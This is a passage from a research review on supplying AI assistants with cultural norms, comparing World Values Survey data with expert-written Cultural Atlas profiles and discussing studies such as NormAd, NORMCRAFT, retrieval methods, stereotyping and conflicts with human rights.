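| Temperature only | 14% | 59% | 18% | 9% | 2.22 |
| Temperature with correction | 19% | 61% | 15% | 6% | 2.07 |

The researchers chose T for each question using people's answers to all the other questions. The calibrated answers came much closer to the human distributions, but the error in the averages didn't change.

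Like CNCA's main test, this one used questions from the same survey as the material in the prompt, so part of the gain is unsurprising. Abels and colleagues also warn that better predictions for a population don't imply better predictions for an individual.

Greco and colleagues defined ten variables from WVS items, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, and had a model write one persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. This covers rare combinations that a sample of a thousand people would miss. But it gives every combination equal weight, even one that nobody fits, so the set as a whole doesn't represent any country.

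The model also filled in the rest of each persona's life, and the resulting personas were far from representative. They came mostly from North America and Europe, with the United States the most common country, and 21 per cent worked in education and academia. A developer could use these personas to check how an assistant treats unusual combinations of values. To represent Indonesia, the developer would first have to weight each persona by the share of Indonesians who resemble it.

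### Retrieving the answers closest to the question

Personas address the variety of opinion, but a developer also has to choose which survey material to include. Retrieval can search the survey for the material most relevant to the request, since a country's views on abortion are of little use in a prompt about a late delivery.

Choenni and Shutova did this in *Self-Alignment*, the source of the five-question technique that Xu and colleagues tested. They turned WVS questions into 237 statements with a gap and two possible answers, such as "Religion is _ to me", and measured how similar the statements were by their overlap in letters and words. The five examples gave the country's majority answers, and the model had to infer the missing answer from the pattern.

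On 117 statements, at least one of Llama 3 8B's ten answers differed from the American majority's. Adding the five examples improved the answers to 73 per cent of these statements and worsened the answers to 18 per cent. Similar examples helped more than random ones. In Indonesian, with Indonesian majority answers, the models' answers improved on 51 to 59 per cent of statements, depending on the model, and got worse on 11 to 39 per cent.

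These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The models' answers varied by chance, so some would have improved on a second attempt even without examples. The models also sometimes agreed with a statement just because the examples before it showed agreement.

Retrieval of this kind doesn't solve the problem of the 51–49 split, because each example still contains only the majority answer. It also treats a 5 and a 6 on a ten-point scale as opposites. Choenni and Shutova recognise the problem and suggest "soft alignment", in which a model would be less certain where people are more divided, but did not test it.

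*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) searches for similar people instead of similar questions. A language model first summarises each WVS respondent's values in one paragraph and their demographics in another. To predict a new person's answer, the system finds the 100 respondents with the most similar demographics, and a second model selects the best three. The summaries of those three respondents' values go into the prompt.

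They tested this on six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. This is a better test than most, although the European survey shares many questions with the WVS. They reduced every answer to one of two sides, and GPT-4o mini predicted the right side 62.0 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent with only the person's demographic details and 49.7 per cent with no information about the person. Using ten similar people instead of three lowered the result slightly, to 60.7 per cent.

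Seo and colleagues also report a large advantage over *Self-Alignment*, which scored 51.2 per cent in their test. But they gave it five random examples, and the main idea of that method is to choose similar ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about which kind of retrieval is better.

To achieve the gain of about four points, an assistant would need to know the user's age, religion, income and education, and for a message to a manager it would need the manager's details as well. It would still be guessing about a person from a group, though a smaller one. In one published example, the system looked for people like a 63-year-old Protestant man in the United States. One match held progressive political views and another valued political moderation. *WorldValuesBench* warns that a participant's values may not represent any of the groups that person belongs to, and a prompt built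 on three people carries this risk.

### What an assistant can do with one reply

A simulation can run a thousand personas and report how their answers are distributed, but an assistant writing to a manager produces one message. If 60 per cent of a population is formal and 40 per cent informal, a single message can't reproduce that split. If the assistant chose a style at random in those proportions, its messages as a whole would match the country, but each user would get a style by chance. A message that compromised between the two styles might suit nobody.

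The most common preference can also be the wrong choice, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that 60 managers in 100 like first names and find a title slightly stiff, while 40 expect a title and are offended by a first name. If the offence is five times as bad as the stiffness, using first names does 40 × 5 = 200 units of harm and using titles does 60 × 1 = 60. The assistant should then use titles, even though most managers prefer first names. Values surveys contain no information about how bad each mistake is.

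The survey can indicate how confident the assistant should be. The table shows how a developer might use the split in answers, with invented figures for the statement about contradicting a manager in front of others.

| Agree–disagree | Norm that keeps the split | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | "People are evenly divided on whether employees may contradict a manager in front of others." | Ask the user, or offer two drafts |
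| 70–30 | "About 70 per cent think employees should not do this, and 30 per cent disagree." | Use the more cautious wording and mention the alternative |
| 95–5 | "Nearly everyone thinks employees should not do this." | Follow the norm unless the user objects |

A prompt can hedge a norm with words like "most people" or state the share of respondents who hold it. Hedging keeps the prompt short, but a model may treat "most people" as "people". Stating the share is more exact and lets a developer check the norm against the data. It also suits questions about what people in a country think, because the model can quote the figure in its reply. There is little evidence that either would improve an assistant's messages.

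Asking the user works best where opinion is divided or a mistake would be serious. An employee who has worked with a manager for two years knows how that manager likes to hear bad news, so an assistant can learn more from asking the employee one question than from any national survey result. But a new employee may not know, and an assistant that asks about everything soon becomes tiresome. When 95 per cent of people agree, the question is unnecessary for nearly all users.

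### Stereotypes

Even when a survey correctly finds that most people in a country prefer indirect criticism, an assistant that assumes everyone there does is stereotyping them. *WorldValuesBench* tests whether models can use demographic attributes, but it advises that a deployed model should not always base its output on them.

The harm falls mainly on people whose views are far from the average. Balinese respondents, for example, make up only 2.3 per cent of the Indonesian sample. If the other respondents supported a statement by 60 to 40 and every Balinese respondent opposed it, overall support would still be 58.6 per cent, and the norm in the prompt would be the same.

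But leaving survey data out doesn't prevent stereotypes, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's windmills and tulip fields showed. Survey figures can even correct some stereotypes, such as the belief that Asians in general put harmony first. It is safer to treat a norm as a starting assumption that anything the user says can override. The developer should also avoid guessing a nationality from a name or a language.

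### When the majority view conflicts with somebody's rights

Some majority answers would be harmful as norms even if nearly everyone agreed with them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a survey question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Only 23 per cent of respondents in Tajikistan answered "never", and most chose an answer between "never" and "always". A program that turned majority answers into norms would add a statement to the prompt that people there think wife-beating is sometimes acceptable.

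Zhou and colleagues studied whether models that give less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) answers are also more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. They asked five models WVS questions without naming a country. To measure how Western a model was, they correlated its similarity to each country's respondents with whether that country is Western. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of a regional charter, and their verdicts agreed with human labels in 91 per cent of a sample of 150.

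| Model | Correlation with Western countries | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | .25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | .23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | .14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | .11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more culturally representative models are more likely to give discriminatory answers, and report that the less WEIRD models were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. That gap appears only when those models are compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did practically no better than Qwen under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and did worst of all under its Southeast Asian counterpart, the ASEAN declaration. Mixed results from five models are weak evidence of a general trade-off between cultural representativeness and respect for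 human rights.

Some of the violations are also questionable. The judges flagged the answer that authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from standing, which describes an abuse without approving of it. Others are clearer, such as agreement that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man". None of the models were given a country's norms, so the study doesn't measure what a norm prompt would do. The Tajik figures are a better warning because they show what such a prompt could contain.

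One response is to filter out every norm that conflicts with human rights. The objection is that this also imposes a culture, since somebody has to decide which rights count and what they require. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association similarly warned against a declaration of rights based only on the values of Western Europe and America. Many of today's countries were still colonies when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration the following year. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written principles, an approach called Constitutional AI, but whoever writes the principles faces the same objection.

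The objection has some force, especially on questions where the charters are vague and people disagree in good faith. It is weaker when it equates a culture with its majority. The 23 per cent of Tajik respondents who said a man may never beat his wife are part of the culture too, and so are the women the norm would affect. An assistant takes a side in a local disagreement whether it adopts the majority view or rejects it. States in Asia, Africa and the Arab world have also adopted their own charters, which Zhou and colleagues found similar in substance to the Universal Declaration.

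A developer can often separate how an assistant speaks from what it endorses. The assistant can use the local form of address and, when a user asks, accurately report what most people in a country believe, without having to act on that belief. For example, the WVS includes a question on whether men make better business executives than women do. Even where most people agree that they do, the assistant should write to a female manager with the same respect as to a male one.

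The separation fails when the manner of speaking itself expresses the inequality, for instance when people expect a woman to defer to male colleagues of her own rank. The assistant can explain what her colleagues may expect and let her decide how to write, rather than silently applying the norm.

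## What does expert-written cultural knowledge contain, and how is it used?

Values surveys contain very little information about manners, so some researchers have turned to expert-written works such as the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website with profiles of more than 70 cultures.

### Who writes the Cultural Atlas

The Cultural Atlas dates from 2016 and is a joint project of the public broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and the state agency Multicultural NSW. According to its *About* page, its purpose is to improve social cohesion in Australia by teaching the public about other cultures' customs.

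Cultural Atlas' *Our Process* describes how an organisation named Mosaica produces the text. Researchers start from published sources, interview members of the community and revise the draft. Community members, other researchers and academics then review it, and SBS gives final approval. Readers can comment after publication, and the researchers change the text if they can verify the comments.

Each profile has more than 10,000 words. Mosaica's *How we write a cultural profile* acknowledges interviews with over 200 community members, which works out to roughly three per profile.

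The Cultural Atlas' *FAQ* acknowledges that most contributors live in Australia. The site warns that long-settled migrants can see their culture differently from people living in their home country now. For example, someone who left Jakarta thirty years ago may describe offices that have since changed. The site also gives extra attention to the groups Australians are most likely to meet. If most migrants from a country belong to a religious minority, the profile may cover that minority at greater length than its share of the country's population would suggest.

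Like nearly all the survey research, the Atlas uses countries as its unit. It does so because Australian migration statistics are organized by country. It advises readers not to use a profile to form expectations of an individual. Using a norm prompt to apply the profile to a particular user goes against that advice.

### What a profile contains

Expert-written cultural profiles come much closer to conversational norms than survey answers do. In the etiquette section of *South Korean Culture*, for example, Evason advises showing respect to older people by "deferring to their opinion, waiting for their input and lowering your gaze". In the communication section, Evason says that South Koreans are generally indirect, often understate their point to keep a conversation harmonious, and seldom give a flat "no" even when they disagree.

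The profile also gives reasons for these habits, which a survey rarely does. Evason traces them partly to Confucian ideas about unequal relationships, in which the junior person owes deference and the senior owes protection. Position, occupation and education affect a person's status, but age often matters more.

A developer could turn this into a usable norm for the message about the delivery schedule, for example that the employee should phrase the doubt as a question and let the manager change the plan without embarrassment. This still requires some inference, because the profile describes disagreement in general and this message is written to a superior. But it requires much less than deriving the norm from an opinion about greater respect for authority.

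Evason writes for Australians who deal with South Koreans, so much of her advice is about interpreting what a Korean person means, such as listening for hesitation and checking with open-ended questions. A Korean employee who asks an assistant for help already knows how to do this and wants the right wording. The etiquette and communication sections don't cover the verb endings that Korean speakers use to show respect, although a speaker has to choose one in almost every sentence.

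The text also rarely indicates how many people follow a custom. "Generally" and "seldom" could describe 60 per cent of South Koreans or 95 per cent, so a developer can't tell whether an assistant should follow the norm or ask the user first. One of the few figures is that more than half of young Koreans value their peers' judgement above that of older people and superiors. The profile describes this as their view "now", but the figure comes from a 2007 study, so it is older than any data in wave 7 of the WVS.

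That figure also weakens the etiquette advice, which has no exception for younger people. A developer who copied only the line about deferring to older people's opinions would miss the qualification, which is on another page of the profile.

The profile is dated 2016, but its reference list includes sources published between 1996 and 2024 (Evason, 2016, *References*), so Mosaica has evidently revised it. The sources include academic work, travel guides, business guides, Hofstede's country scores and Pew surveys. Expert-written norms are therefore not entirely independent of survey data.

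### From a country name to a specific rule

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test built on the Atlas, examines how much information a model needs to judge whether behaviour is acceptable in a country. It uses the Atlas's sections on basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts for 75 countries. It leaves out the communication sections, which would be more relevant to the message to the manager.

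For each story, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a specific rule of thumb from the norms in the Atlas, a more abstract value behind the rule, and the story itself, which is a few sentences long. In most stories someone follows or breaks the rule, but in about a third the rule is unrelated to what happens. The stories contain no hint of the country. The model under test has to say whether the behaviour is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither.

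Filtering with GPT-4 left 2,633 stories. Crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked 300 of them against the text of the Atlas and approved about 84 per cent of the details. This shows that the stories mostly match the Atlas, but people in the 75 countries may still disagree with them.

In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model sees one of three kinds of context:

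| Context | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Country | Egypt |
| Country and value | Egypt, and respect and appreciation for the host's effort |
| Rule of thumb | Leaving a little food on the plate signifies abundance and shows appreciation |

The correct answer is no, but the value alone isn't enough to determine it. Michael is trying to show appreciation, and in many countries an empty plate would do so. A model also needs information about how Egyptian guests show appreciation.

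*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a slightly corrected set of stories with seven newer models, five of them small and open. The table combines these results with three from the original test and shows the percentage of stories each model judged correctly.

| Model | Country | Country and value | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55 | 63 | 69 |
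| Mistral 7B (original test) | 56 | 59 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56 | 63 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65 | 72 | 93 |
| Average of the seven newer models | 55 | 61 | 78 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Luna an abstract value raised its score by about 7 points, and replacing the country and value with the specific rule raised it by another 27. The pattern was similar for GPT-4, although Luna, as a 2026 model, might have been expected to need the rule much less. People did well with either kind of help. Two graduate students scored 96 per cent when given the rule, and students from India, China and South Korea scored 92 per cent when given their own country and a value, though on only 36 stories.

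Gifts were the hardest subject in both studies. Norms about them can be very exact, such as a rule that a bouquet should have an odd number of flowers but never 13. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly objected to a gift of 11 roses even when the prompt included that rule. The newer models differed greatly when Singh and colleagues gave them only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 19 of 22 gifts that broke a Latin American norm, while Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted one.

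### Stories to which the rule doesn't apply

The scores in the table understate how useful country names and values are. For stories where the rule is irrelevant, the correct answer is "neither", but a model given only a country has no information about which rule the researchers had in mind.

Singh and colleagues give the example of Maria, who arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The hidden rule is about dressing neatly, which the story doesn't mention, so the correct answer is "neither". A model given only the word "Peru" as context will naturally judge whether Maria was polite, and its answer will be marked wrong.

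Such stories make up 30 per cent of the corrected set, and leaving them out shows more fairly what each kind of context adds. The percentages below follow from the accuracy rates that Singh and colleagues report for the other stories.

| Model | Country | Country and value | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 86 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Average of the seven newer models | 76 | 82 | 92 |

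On these stories, giving GPT-5.6 Luna the value closes about a third of the gap between its score with the country name and its score with the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores almost the same with either. Gemini reasons before answering and Luna did not, which may explain part of the difference, but having Luna write a short rationale first barely changed its overall score with the country name alone. The Atlas has also been public since 2016 and the NormAd stories since 2024, so both could have been in either model's training data.

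The test of Gemini covers different norms from the test that found models poor at telling which countries' everyday norms stand out, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for rules that are appropriate in one country but inappropriate elsewhere, and took them from a website that already listed them, so they are the kind of custom models handle best.

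The average also does not show how often a model fails to notice that something breaks a norm, which is the mistake that matters most for an assistant. When Singh and colleagues removed the "neither" option, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 40 per cent of violations when the prompt gave only the country, 25 per cent when it gave the value and 3 per cent when it gave the rule.

These tests do not compare survey-derived norms with expert-written ones, because NormAd derives its values from the expert-written rules. For example, it derives "respect for the host's time" from a rule about arriving punctually. The WVS has nothing nearly as specific. A prompt saying that most Egyptians would welcome greater respect for authority would probably help a model less with the example of Michael's plate than NormAd's value did.

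The stories with irrelevant rules are a poor test of a model's knowledge of a country, but when the rule is shown, they are a good test of whether the model can recognise that it doesn't apply. An assistant needs this ability if a developer puts ten Egyptian norms in its prompt, because most of them will be irrelevant to any given request. In the original three-way test with the rule shown, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 84 per cent of the irrelevant rules and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 72 per cent.

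The small models did much worse. Singh and colleagues asked them only whether a rule was relevant to the story. On average, the five small models were 38 percentage points more likely to call a relevant rule irrelevant when the character broke it than when the character followed it. They apparently confused "this rule doesn't apply" with "this behaviour is wrong". An assistant with this fault would tend to leave out a norm just when the user needs a warning. The two larger models did not have this problem.

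Telling models what "neither" means raised the share of irrelevant rules they recognised from 47 to 80 per cent across the seven models, but lowered accuracy on the other stories from 92 to 79 per cent. A developer who instructs an assistant to ignore norms that don't apply should therefore check that it still follows those that do.

NormAd has other uses besides testing judgement. *Cultural Compass* (2026), for example, uses its norms to detect violations in chatbots' replies.

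### A separate model for choosing norms

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, the norm generator, to choose norms. The generator reads the user's request and writes up to three norms that seem relevant. A second model receives the request with those norms and writes the reply. This second model needs no extra training, so one generator can serve many models.

To train the generator, the researchers started from 610 written norms, or seeds, from 124 countries and regions. About 40 per cent of the training examples go back to NormAd, and so to the Cultural Atlas. The rest come from CultureAtlas, a separate dataset with a confusingly similar name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the seeds into short scenarios of three kinds, which the South Korean custom of removing one's shoes can illustrate:

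- Prospective: a student is about to enter a friend's home.
- Adherence: the student takes off her shoes at the door.
- Violation: the student walks in with her shoes on.

The generator has to produce the same norm for each version of the situation, that people take off their shoes before entering a home. This is meant to make it infer the norm from the situation, whatever the person in it does. Small models that treat a broken rule as irrelevant need this training. Of the 610 seeds, 340 had all three versions and the other 270 had only a violation.

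The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a collection of requests that each come with a reference norm. Zhang and colleagues used two measures. Coverage is the percentage of replies that contain at least one claim matching the reference norm. Faithfulness is the average percentage of a reply's claims about norms that match the reference norm. If a reply makes four claims about norms and one matches, it counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness.

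Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, wrote all the replies in the table. The generator was the larger Qwen3.5-9B unless the table names another model.

| Source of the norms | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| None, after fine-tuning the replying model | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Retrieval by shared words | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Retrieval by similar meaning | 49.1 | 27.8 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
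| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| NORMCRAFT's trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9 | 45.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |

The trained generator raised coverage from 52.4 to 76.8 per cent. An untrained copy of the same model achieved 20 of those 24 points, so most of the gain came from having a second, larger model write down relevant norms before the first one replied. Training did more for faithfulness, adding another 10 points, because the generator got better at leaving out norms that didn't match.

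The strongest closed models covered more of the reference norms than NORMCRAFT's generator, without any special training. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 84.3 per cent of them, though its replies also contained more claims that didn't match. NORMCRAFT's generator scored slightly higher on faithfulness than all three closed models. A developer with access to a strong model could therefore get much of the benefit by asking it for the relevant norms first. Training a small generator makes more sense where cost or privacy rules out a large one.

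A small human evaluation further weakens the case for training. Two people scored replies to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written each one. The trained generator scored 73 per cent for coverage and 45.8 for faithfulness, while the untrained one, prompted with three examples, scored 75 and 47.6. With so few questions, neither difference is meaningful, but there is no sign that training beats a prompt with three good examples. Both systems were clearly better than using no norms, which scored 51 per cent for coverage.

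### Why retrieval failed

The retrieval results are the most relevant to developers who want to use the Cultural Atlas. Both retrieval methods searched the generator's training statements and gave the replying model the three closest matches. With these matches, the model did slightly worse on SafeWorld than with no norms.

Retrieved norms did far more damage on CultureBank, a second set of questions drawn from TikTok and Reddit posts, where coverage fell from 81 per cent without norms to between 45 and 50 per cent with retrieved ones. The trained generator left coverage almost unchanged, at 82 per cent, and raised faithfulness from 17 to 28 per cent.

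A text can resemble a question without being relevant to it. If an employee asks how to word a warning to a manager in South Korea about a late delivery, a search for "South Korea", "manager" and "late" might return a norm about punctuality, because both concern lateness in South Korea. A reminder to be on time would only lead the model's answer off topic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to retrieval, though. The collection had 610 seeds for 124 countries and regions, or about five norms each on average, so it must often have lacked the one a question needed. The generator could draw on everything Qwen had learned in its original training. Full Atlas profiles would provide more material to search, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test retrieval from them. Their result shows only that a model shouldn't be given the nearest norm regardless of whether it fits.

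SafeWorld also doesn't test whether a model can recognise that no norm applies, which is the hardest part of choosing one. Every question has a reference norm, and 291 of the 483 explicitly ask which norm somebody has violated. A generator that always offers a norm is not penalised on such questions, but in everyday use it might add unwanted cultural advice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for sunscreen advice, where the system also recommends suitable clothing. Some travellers would welcome this, while others would find it intrusive.

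It is also unclear how much the best current models would gain. The trained generator improved SafeWorld coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points for all fourteen replying models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and the gains generally shrank as models grew. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the main results, although its scores agreed fairly well with those of the human scorers.

### When two norms apply

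Sometimes relevant norms conflict. The South Korean profile recommends full eye contact in a discussion but a lowered gaze with elders, which leaves it unclear what to do in a discussion with an elderly colleague. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no way to resolve such conflicts and doesn't give a confidence level for each norm.

The same difficulty could affect the message about the delivery schedule. Suppose a 56-year-old employee in Seoul is writing to a 38-year-old manager. The employee owes the manager deference because of the manager's position, but the manager owes the employee deference because of age, which according to Evason is "often" the stronger consideration. Neither the profile nor a generator trained on thousands of similar profiles could determine which prevails in this office.

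## Do survey-derived or expert-written norms work better?

Expert-written norms fit a conversation more closely than survey-derived ones, but there is little direct evidence that they work better. *From Surveys to Narratives*, the closest comparison, trained models on both kinds of material and found a clear advantage for written norms in only one of three models.

### Training on surveys, Wikipedia and written norms

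The researchers worked with ten settings, each of which pairs a language with one or two countries, such as Korean with South Korea or Spanish with Argentina and Mexico. For each setting, they trained a separate version of a model on one of three sources or on a combination:

- WVS questions and answers, including reworded copies;
- the text of a Wikipedia article about the culture;
- records from NormAd, whose rules and stories go back to the Cultural Atlas.

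They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and repeated each run three times.

In one test, each version labeled 68,607 posts and comments from 59 datasets, mostly for whether they were offensive or hateful. The other test was MMLU, an exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where a change in cultural values should make no difference.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the ten versions of a model stayed distinct from one another. They tested every version on every setting's posts and calculated a score called C-DIST:

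C-DIST = average over all settings of (F1 score of the setting's own version / highest F1 score of any version on that setting's posts)

If the Turkish version scores 40 on Turkish posts and the Greek version scores 50 on them, the Turkish setting contributes 40/50, or 0.8. If the Korean version scores highest on Korean posts, the Korean setting contributes 1. The overall score is meant to reach 1.0 when every version is the best for its own setting.

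| Training data | C-DIST, Llama | C-DIST, Gemma | C-DIST, Qwen | F1 on posts, Llama | F1 on posts, Gemma | F1 on posts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
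| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Adding NormAd to the survey made the versions more distinct in all three models, by 0.13 for Llama but only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. NormAd alone beat the survey alone only with Llama. Adding Wikipedia to the other two sources reduced distinctiveness every time.

These gains are hard to interpret because C-DIST can be high either when the versions are well specialised or when they are all alike. If training had no effect and all ten versions were identical, each would tie for the best result on its own posts, and the score would be a perfect 1.0. Qwen's 0.92 with the survey alone may partly reflect similarity between its versions.

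The researchers published every Llama version's score on every setting, which lets us separate the two explanations. Most of the rise in C-DIST came from the versions doing better everywhere. With the survey alone, versions averaged 0.76 of the best result on their own posts and 0.72 on other settings' posts. Adding NormAd raised these averages to nearly 0.9 and about 0.8, so the advantage on a version's own posts doubled, but only from about 0.04 to 0.08. With the survey alone, the Spanish and Chinese versions were the best of the ten on their own posts, and the Spanish version also came first on seven other settings' posts. With NormAd added, only the Spanish version was the best on its own posts.

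Adding NormAd to the survey data raised Llama's score on the labelling task by 11 points but changed Gemma's and Qwen's by less than one. No trained version of Gemma or Qwen did as well as the untrained model. The labels are also only loosely related to manners. For instance, the three Chinese datasets cover spam, social bias and a model's stance on values, not offensive language.

Training on the survey alone lowered Llama's MMLU score from 45.4 to 42.8, and adding NormAd raised it to 50.4. With NormAd alone, the score fell to 19.6 for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma. These low scores probably reflect problems with answer format rather than lost knowledge, because 72 per cent of Llama's answers and 83 per cent of Gemma's were not in a usable form. WVS items are multiple-choice questions, like those in MMLU, so the survey may have helped the combination mainly by preserving the models' ability to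 answer in that format.

The sources also differed in length and in how closely they matched the target cultures. NormAd supplied 102,705 tokens for the Arabic setting and only 6,784 for the Korean one, while the Wikipedia articles supplied 8,990 and 5,678. The articles for the American, Brazilian and Latin American settings described the cultures of England, Portugal and Spain, so Wikipedia's poor results are weak evidence about encyclopaedia text in general. NormAd has about 35 stories per country, so its 209 records for the American setting presumably came from several English-speaking countries.

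The largest gap in this evidence is that it all concerns training data. Training changes how a model answers everything, whereas a norm in a prompt helps only if the model identifies it as relevant and uses it. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of norm a developer should put in a prompt. It also includes no conversations. CNCA compared survey-derived norms with a country prompt, and NORMCRAFT compared mostly expert-based norms with no norms, but their tasks and scores are too different to compare the results. A direct test would give one strong model the same requests with the country's name alone, with survey-derived norms, with expert-written norms and with both kinds of norms. People from the country would rate the replies without knowing which prompt produced them.

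### Curated text or web search

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, compared two ways of grounding a model, which means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt. The text they added was cultural, but it was neither survey data nor expert-written. One method drew on a knowledge base of about 468,000 short documents, including Wikipedia summaries, names of dishes and landmarks, practices described on TikTok and Reddit, and a list of stereotypes. The Wikipedia summaries came from the CultureAtlas dataset, not the Cultural Atlas. The other method used Google search and was available only for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

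Search helped most with facts. On questions about everyday life in Ethiopia, Gemini's accuracy rose from 60.3 per cent to 74.2 per cent with search, but only to 62.9 per cent with the best version of the knowledge base. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without help, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club.

Search also gave Gemini its best results on NormAd's stories, but the Cultural Atlas is online, so a search could have found the page a story came from, which weakens this evidence. The knowledge base helped less reliably. It often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, much like the problem that made retrieval fail in the NORMCRAFT study. Asking the model to discard irrelevant documents first helped a little.

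Gemini did worse on a test of stereotypes with search than without it. It had to guess the nationality of, for example, somebody described as "a fighter", and the correct response was to say that it was unsure. With search, it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

Human judges saw no benefit from giving a model either a knowledge base or search. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had Gemini write short stories set in ten countries, about situations such as a guest arriving for dinner at an acceptable time. Nine people from each country then rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4, without knowing how Gemini had produced them. Ratings did not differ significantly between Gemini unaided, with the knowledge base and with search (p = .83), and the study was large enough to almost certainly detect even a moderate effect. Search sometimes made Gemini summarise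 a subject instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings, so it might do better with clearer instructions.

The researchers distinguish between knowing facts about a culture and being able to write like somebody who has lived in it. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may turn facts into convincing prose more easily. But the result is a reason not to choose between survey-derived and expert-written norms by multiple-choice scores, because a source that helps a model pass a test on Indonesian customs may not improve its message to the Indonesian manager.

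### Weighing the tradeoffs

Because there are so few direct comparisons, the choice depends largely on the properties of the sources. The table compares the WVS with the Cultural Atlas, the sources of most norms discussed so far.

| | Survey-derived norms | Expert-written norms | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 92 countries and regions, together with the European survey | More than 70 cultures | Survey, slightly |
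| Comparability | Largely the same questions everywhere, though interview methods differ | Similar headings, but no common scale | Survey |
| Representativeness | A national sample, usually of 1,000 or more | Published sources and about three interviews per profile, with most contributors living in Australia | Survey |
| Detail | Exact shares for each answer, without reasons | Over 10,000 words per profile, with reasons but few figures | Depends on the purpose |
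| Situational fit | Almost nothing about how people talk | Sections on etiquette and communication | Expert |
| Age of the data | 2017 to 2022 for wave 7 | Mixed, with sources from 1996 to 2024 in the South Korean profile | Survey, for knowing the date |
| Cost of adding a country | About 1,200 interviews | A few interviews, research and review | Expert |
| Traceability | Anyone can recalculate a percentage | Readers can check references, but not the interviews | Survey |
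| Risk of stereotype | High if the norm gives only the majority answer | High if a model reads "generally" as "always" | Neither |

The survey has the advantage in more rows, but some rows matter more than others. For the message about the delivery schedule, situational fit matters most, because even a representative survey answer is of little use if it addresses a different question. Specific rules also helped more than abstract values on NormAd's stories, which is consistent with this.

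Yao and colleagues describe surveys as population-grounded evidence, unlike data that a model generates from a description of a culture. A representative sample matters most where people disagree, since a few interviews can't establish what share of Koreans want more deference at work. But if nearly everyone in a country follows the same custom, a few well-informed people can describe it accurately, just as a linguist can learn a language's forms of address from a handful of native speakers.

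An assistant that serves people in different countries needs norms that can be compared. A Dutch employee who writes to an Indonesian manager needs to know how expectations differ, but experts who profile the two countries separately may call both "polite" and mean different things. Asking people in both countries the same survey question avoids this problem, provided they understand it in the same way.

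Costs differ mainly when a developer needs new data. For *NormViz* (2026), a test of whether models recognise norms in pictures, researchers recruited 212 people in 16 countries to check 8,456 pairs of images. Three people checked each pair, for a total of about 25,000 judgements. Surveying the same countries to the usual WVS standard would take roughly 19,000 interviews. The 212 people can check whether a norm is recognisable, but their answers can't show how many people hold it.

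Survey answers are easier to trace than expert-written norms, but only until a model rewrites the answers as norms. The model may add claims that no answer supports, as it did in CNCA's norms. A developer can keep this advantage by storing the original question and percentages beside each norm.

### A survey for one country

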